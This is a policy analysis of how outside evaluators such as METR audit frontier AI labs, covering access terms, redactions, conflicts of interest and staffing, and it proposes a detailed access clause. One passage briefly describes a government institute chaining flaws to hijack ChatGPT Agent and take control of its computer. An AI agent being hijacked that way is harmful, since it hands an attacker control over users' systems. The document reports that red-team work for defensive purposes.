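On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic expects evaluators to be expert in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they assess.

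Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

The old terms were formally stricter, since they let Anthropic block publication altogether. They still applied to a METR review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published five days after the announcement. The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the August risk report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. Two weeks later, METR published an assessment under the new terms, with extensive redactions. Evaluators with deeper access have more confidential information to write about, so the right to redact matters more as access improves.

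### METR's estimate of research acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. The answers are directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which depends on a doubling of the normal rate of progress.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) singles out the dates when each model became available to most employees, which let METR place unreleased models on the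 same timeline as released ones.

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's internal capability index, which is modelled on Epoch AI's. The main result is a ratio of two rates:

speed-up = yearly gain in score since October 2025 / yearly gain before then ≈ 1.9

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

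Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up model improvement by the same amount, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run.

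METR worked entirely from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. A higher grade of access therefore does not always include the lower ones. An evaluator can work inside a company for eleven weeks without ever querying the company's best model. An access clause should list each kind of access separately.

### A true statement that told readers too little

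In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration behind one leading indicator, got 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

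The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. In Anthropic's example of a ninefold normal gain, 1.97 corresponds to a 76-fold yearly gain (9^1.97 ≈ 76), and the threshold of 2 corresponds to an 81-fold gain. METR's confidence interval is far too wide to distinguish the two. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, so the company was not hiding an emergency. But its public wording made a borderline case sound clear, which understated the acceleration.

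An auditor who checked only whether the sentence was true might well have passed it. A protocol could prevent this by requiring the lab to publish its estimate and range for any quantity that triggers a duty, not just whether it thinks the quantity is above the threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could disclose where this affected its findings. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

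Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The reason is fair, since publishing a faster training method would undermine an effort to slow the race. But withholding such information also benefits the company commercially, and an outsider who cannot see the text cannot tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

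Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The company had earlier said that independent evaluators would monitor such figures. The public knows about the change only because METR was free to mention it. At a minimum, an access clause should guarantee evaluators the freedom to report what a lab withheld.

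A shared protocol could add three safeguards for redacted reports. A second evaluator could read the unredacted report and publish a separate opinion, so that readers would not depend on one team's judgement. Someone outside the lab could approve each redaction against an agreed list of reasons. Redactions could also expire, perhaps after 18 months, since an old training method is less useful to a rival. The public would still not see the evidence immediately, but it would be riskier for a lab to black out a passage merely because it was embarrassing.

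### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the dismissals on 1 October and linked them to the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

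In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that OpenAI and the researchers give very different accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

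The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak said the company's stated reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

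Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether OpenAI had good grounds. It may have, since even a well-meaning researcher can disclose something that harms the company or helps an attacker. But the effect on other staff is the same either way. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had previously been normal. Employees who do not know which message could end their careers will probably say less to the next evaluator.

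The protocol should include a rule, written in advance, on what lab staff may discuss with outside evaluators. The rule could name the evaluators, list the permitted subjects, and give staff and evaluators a secure channel. A lab could still dismiss someone who sent trade secrets to a rival. But before dismissing someone over a conversation with an evaluator, it would have to show an outside arbitrator which part of the rule the employee had broken.

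### Who pays and who chooses

METR takes no cash from the labs it assesses, but it accepts free tokens for using their models. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the labs' main product and are worth a great deal of money. SE Gyges also cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Another concern is the $10 million METR received from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits having no proof. Even if that suspicion is wrong, the rules that govern accountants would probably disqualify some METR staff from assessing Anthropic.

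The prospect of a job at the company being evaluated is a subtler conflict of interest than fees. Karpf predicts that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid employees with the same skills will eventually apply to join them. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a role, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

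So far METR has acted independently of the companies it evaluates. It said publicly that Anthropic's evidence in February was inadequate and that the August report should have been worded differently. But METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives an evaluator a reason to criticise only the largest problems, and readers will not learn about the others.

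Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen would have risked losing a valuable customer by auditing strictly. But payment by the inspected company does not always undermine an inspection. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its income from fees on those banks. It sets the fees itself, and a bank that dislikes its examiner cannot ask for a different one.

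The labs could copy that arrangement by using the common fund and random assignment already suggested for security auditors. They would use the same fund to pay for tokens. They could also agree not to hire any evaluator who had assessed them in the past year, much as US law restricts companies from hiring their auditors into senior financial posts.

### Standards for an AI audit

When an auditor reports finding no serious problems at a lab, readers need to know how long and how thoroughly it looked. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest involves a time-limited audit with restricted access, similar to what labs already allowed. The highest would involve continuous verification that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive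 the auditor, and might be strong enough to support an international treaty.

METR's access to Anthropic lasted much longer than an ordinary model test, but it fell well short of AVERI's highest level. Anthropic could decline individual requests and withdraw a planned check, which would have helped it mislead METR if it had wanted to.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower review, which checks only whether a company has followed its own safety framework. It offers a minimal and a more demanding option for each of several practical choices, such as who conducts the review, what information they use and how much they disclose. This kind of review is easier than a general judgement about safety, but its value depends on how precise the framework is.

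In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, wants evaluators to act more like scientists, investigating open questions and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Rival labs could then learn from one another's methods, and readers could tell a good evaluator from a lenient one. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, shows how much redaction can limit the evidence an evaluator publishes.

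A protocol needs outside evaluators to do both audits and research. Auditors can already check facts, such as whether a lab ran a test on the agreed date or how long it took to carry out a halt order. Whether a model is likely to resist human control is a research question, and certifying an answer to it would be worse than issuing no certificate. Evaluators should report audit results and research findings separately.

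### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models. Taxpayers fund them, so they do not depend on fees from developers, and their staff can use classified information about weapons and hackers that private evaluators may never see.

Labs have given government evaluators access to more than their public products. In 2025 OpenAI let CAISI examine ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer for a user. CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and gave the attacker control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day. The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse using unreleased prototypes and models with some safeguards removed.

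Neither institute could compel a lab to cooperate in those tests, however, and neither had powers like those of biosafety inspectors, who can suspend a laboratory's registration. The European Commission has more authority. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses. But a government evaluator may soften a finding that embarrasses a national champion, and a foreign lab will worry about what else the evaluator's staff are looking for. The signatories could accept government tests as evidence on particular dangers and still require a private evaluator for the rest.

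### Secrets and staffing

Every evaluator a lab admits is another person who could leak its secrets or have them stolen. METR (2026) reported two security incidents at METR that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had mistakenly exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The usual safeguard is to keep the material at the lab. Anthropic had METR's team use company equipment and workspace, which fits this approach. This protects the documents, but evaluators could still leak what they remember.

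The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. METR has about 35 employees, by SE Gyges's account, while Anthropic has thousands. If METR put six people into each of the six companies that signed the Accord, it would need 36, more than its entire staff. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development, and struggle to build benchmarks fast enough and to read all the safety claims developers make.

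The main constraint on outside evaluation is now the shortage of people who can judge a frontier training run, and the labs want to hire them too. Money is less of a constraint, as METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Ordinary auditors can compare timestamps, hashes and lists of chips, which would leave specialists free to study the models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Such tests would also ease the shortage, because a small team could reuse them at every lab.

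### Terms for an access clause

"Employee-like access" could describe many arrangements, because employees' access depends on their role. The table shows how a shared clause could be more exact.

| Term | Wording that leaves it open | Wording that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Records | "Relevant information" | All logs, test results and internal risk assessments for run D |
| Models | "Appropriate model access" | Every snapshot that staff use, with and without safeguards |
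| Period | "Ongoing" | From 30 days before the run until 90 days after training ends |
| Choice of evaluator | "A qualified third party" | Drawn by lot from a published list |
| Payment | "No conflict of interest" | Fees and tokens paid from a common fund |
| Conversations with staff | "Employees will cooperate" | Any employee may speak privately on listed subjects, and an arbitrator reviews any related dismissal |
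| Publication | "Findings will be shared" | Conclusions within 30 days, with no veto |
| Redaction | "Sensitive information may be removed" | Only for listed reasons, with each removal marked and reviewed after 18 months |
| Serious findings | "The company will consider them" | The run halts until the evaluator confirms a fix |
| Ending access | Nothing | 90 days' notice and a published reason |

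The evaluator's freedom to report refusals protects the other terms of access. A lab always knows more than its evaluator and can usually find a plausible reason to delay a request. In drug trials, by contrast, a monitoring committee sees results that the company must not see. The evaluator could publish a short statement on the first of every month, listing how many requests it had made, how many the lab had refused, and how long the oldest had been waiting. A statement that listed 40 requests, 12 refusals and a wait of 70 days would reveal nothing about how the lab trains its models, but it would give rival labs reason to ask for an explanation.
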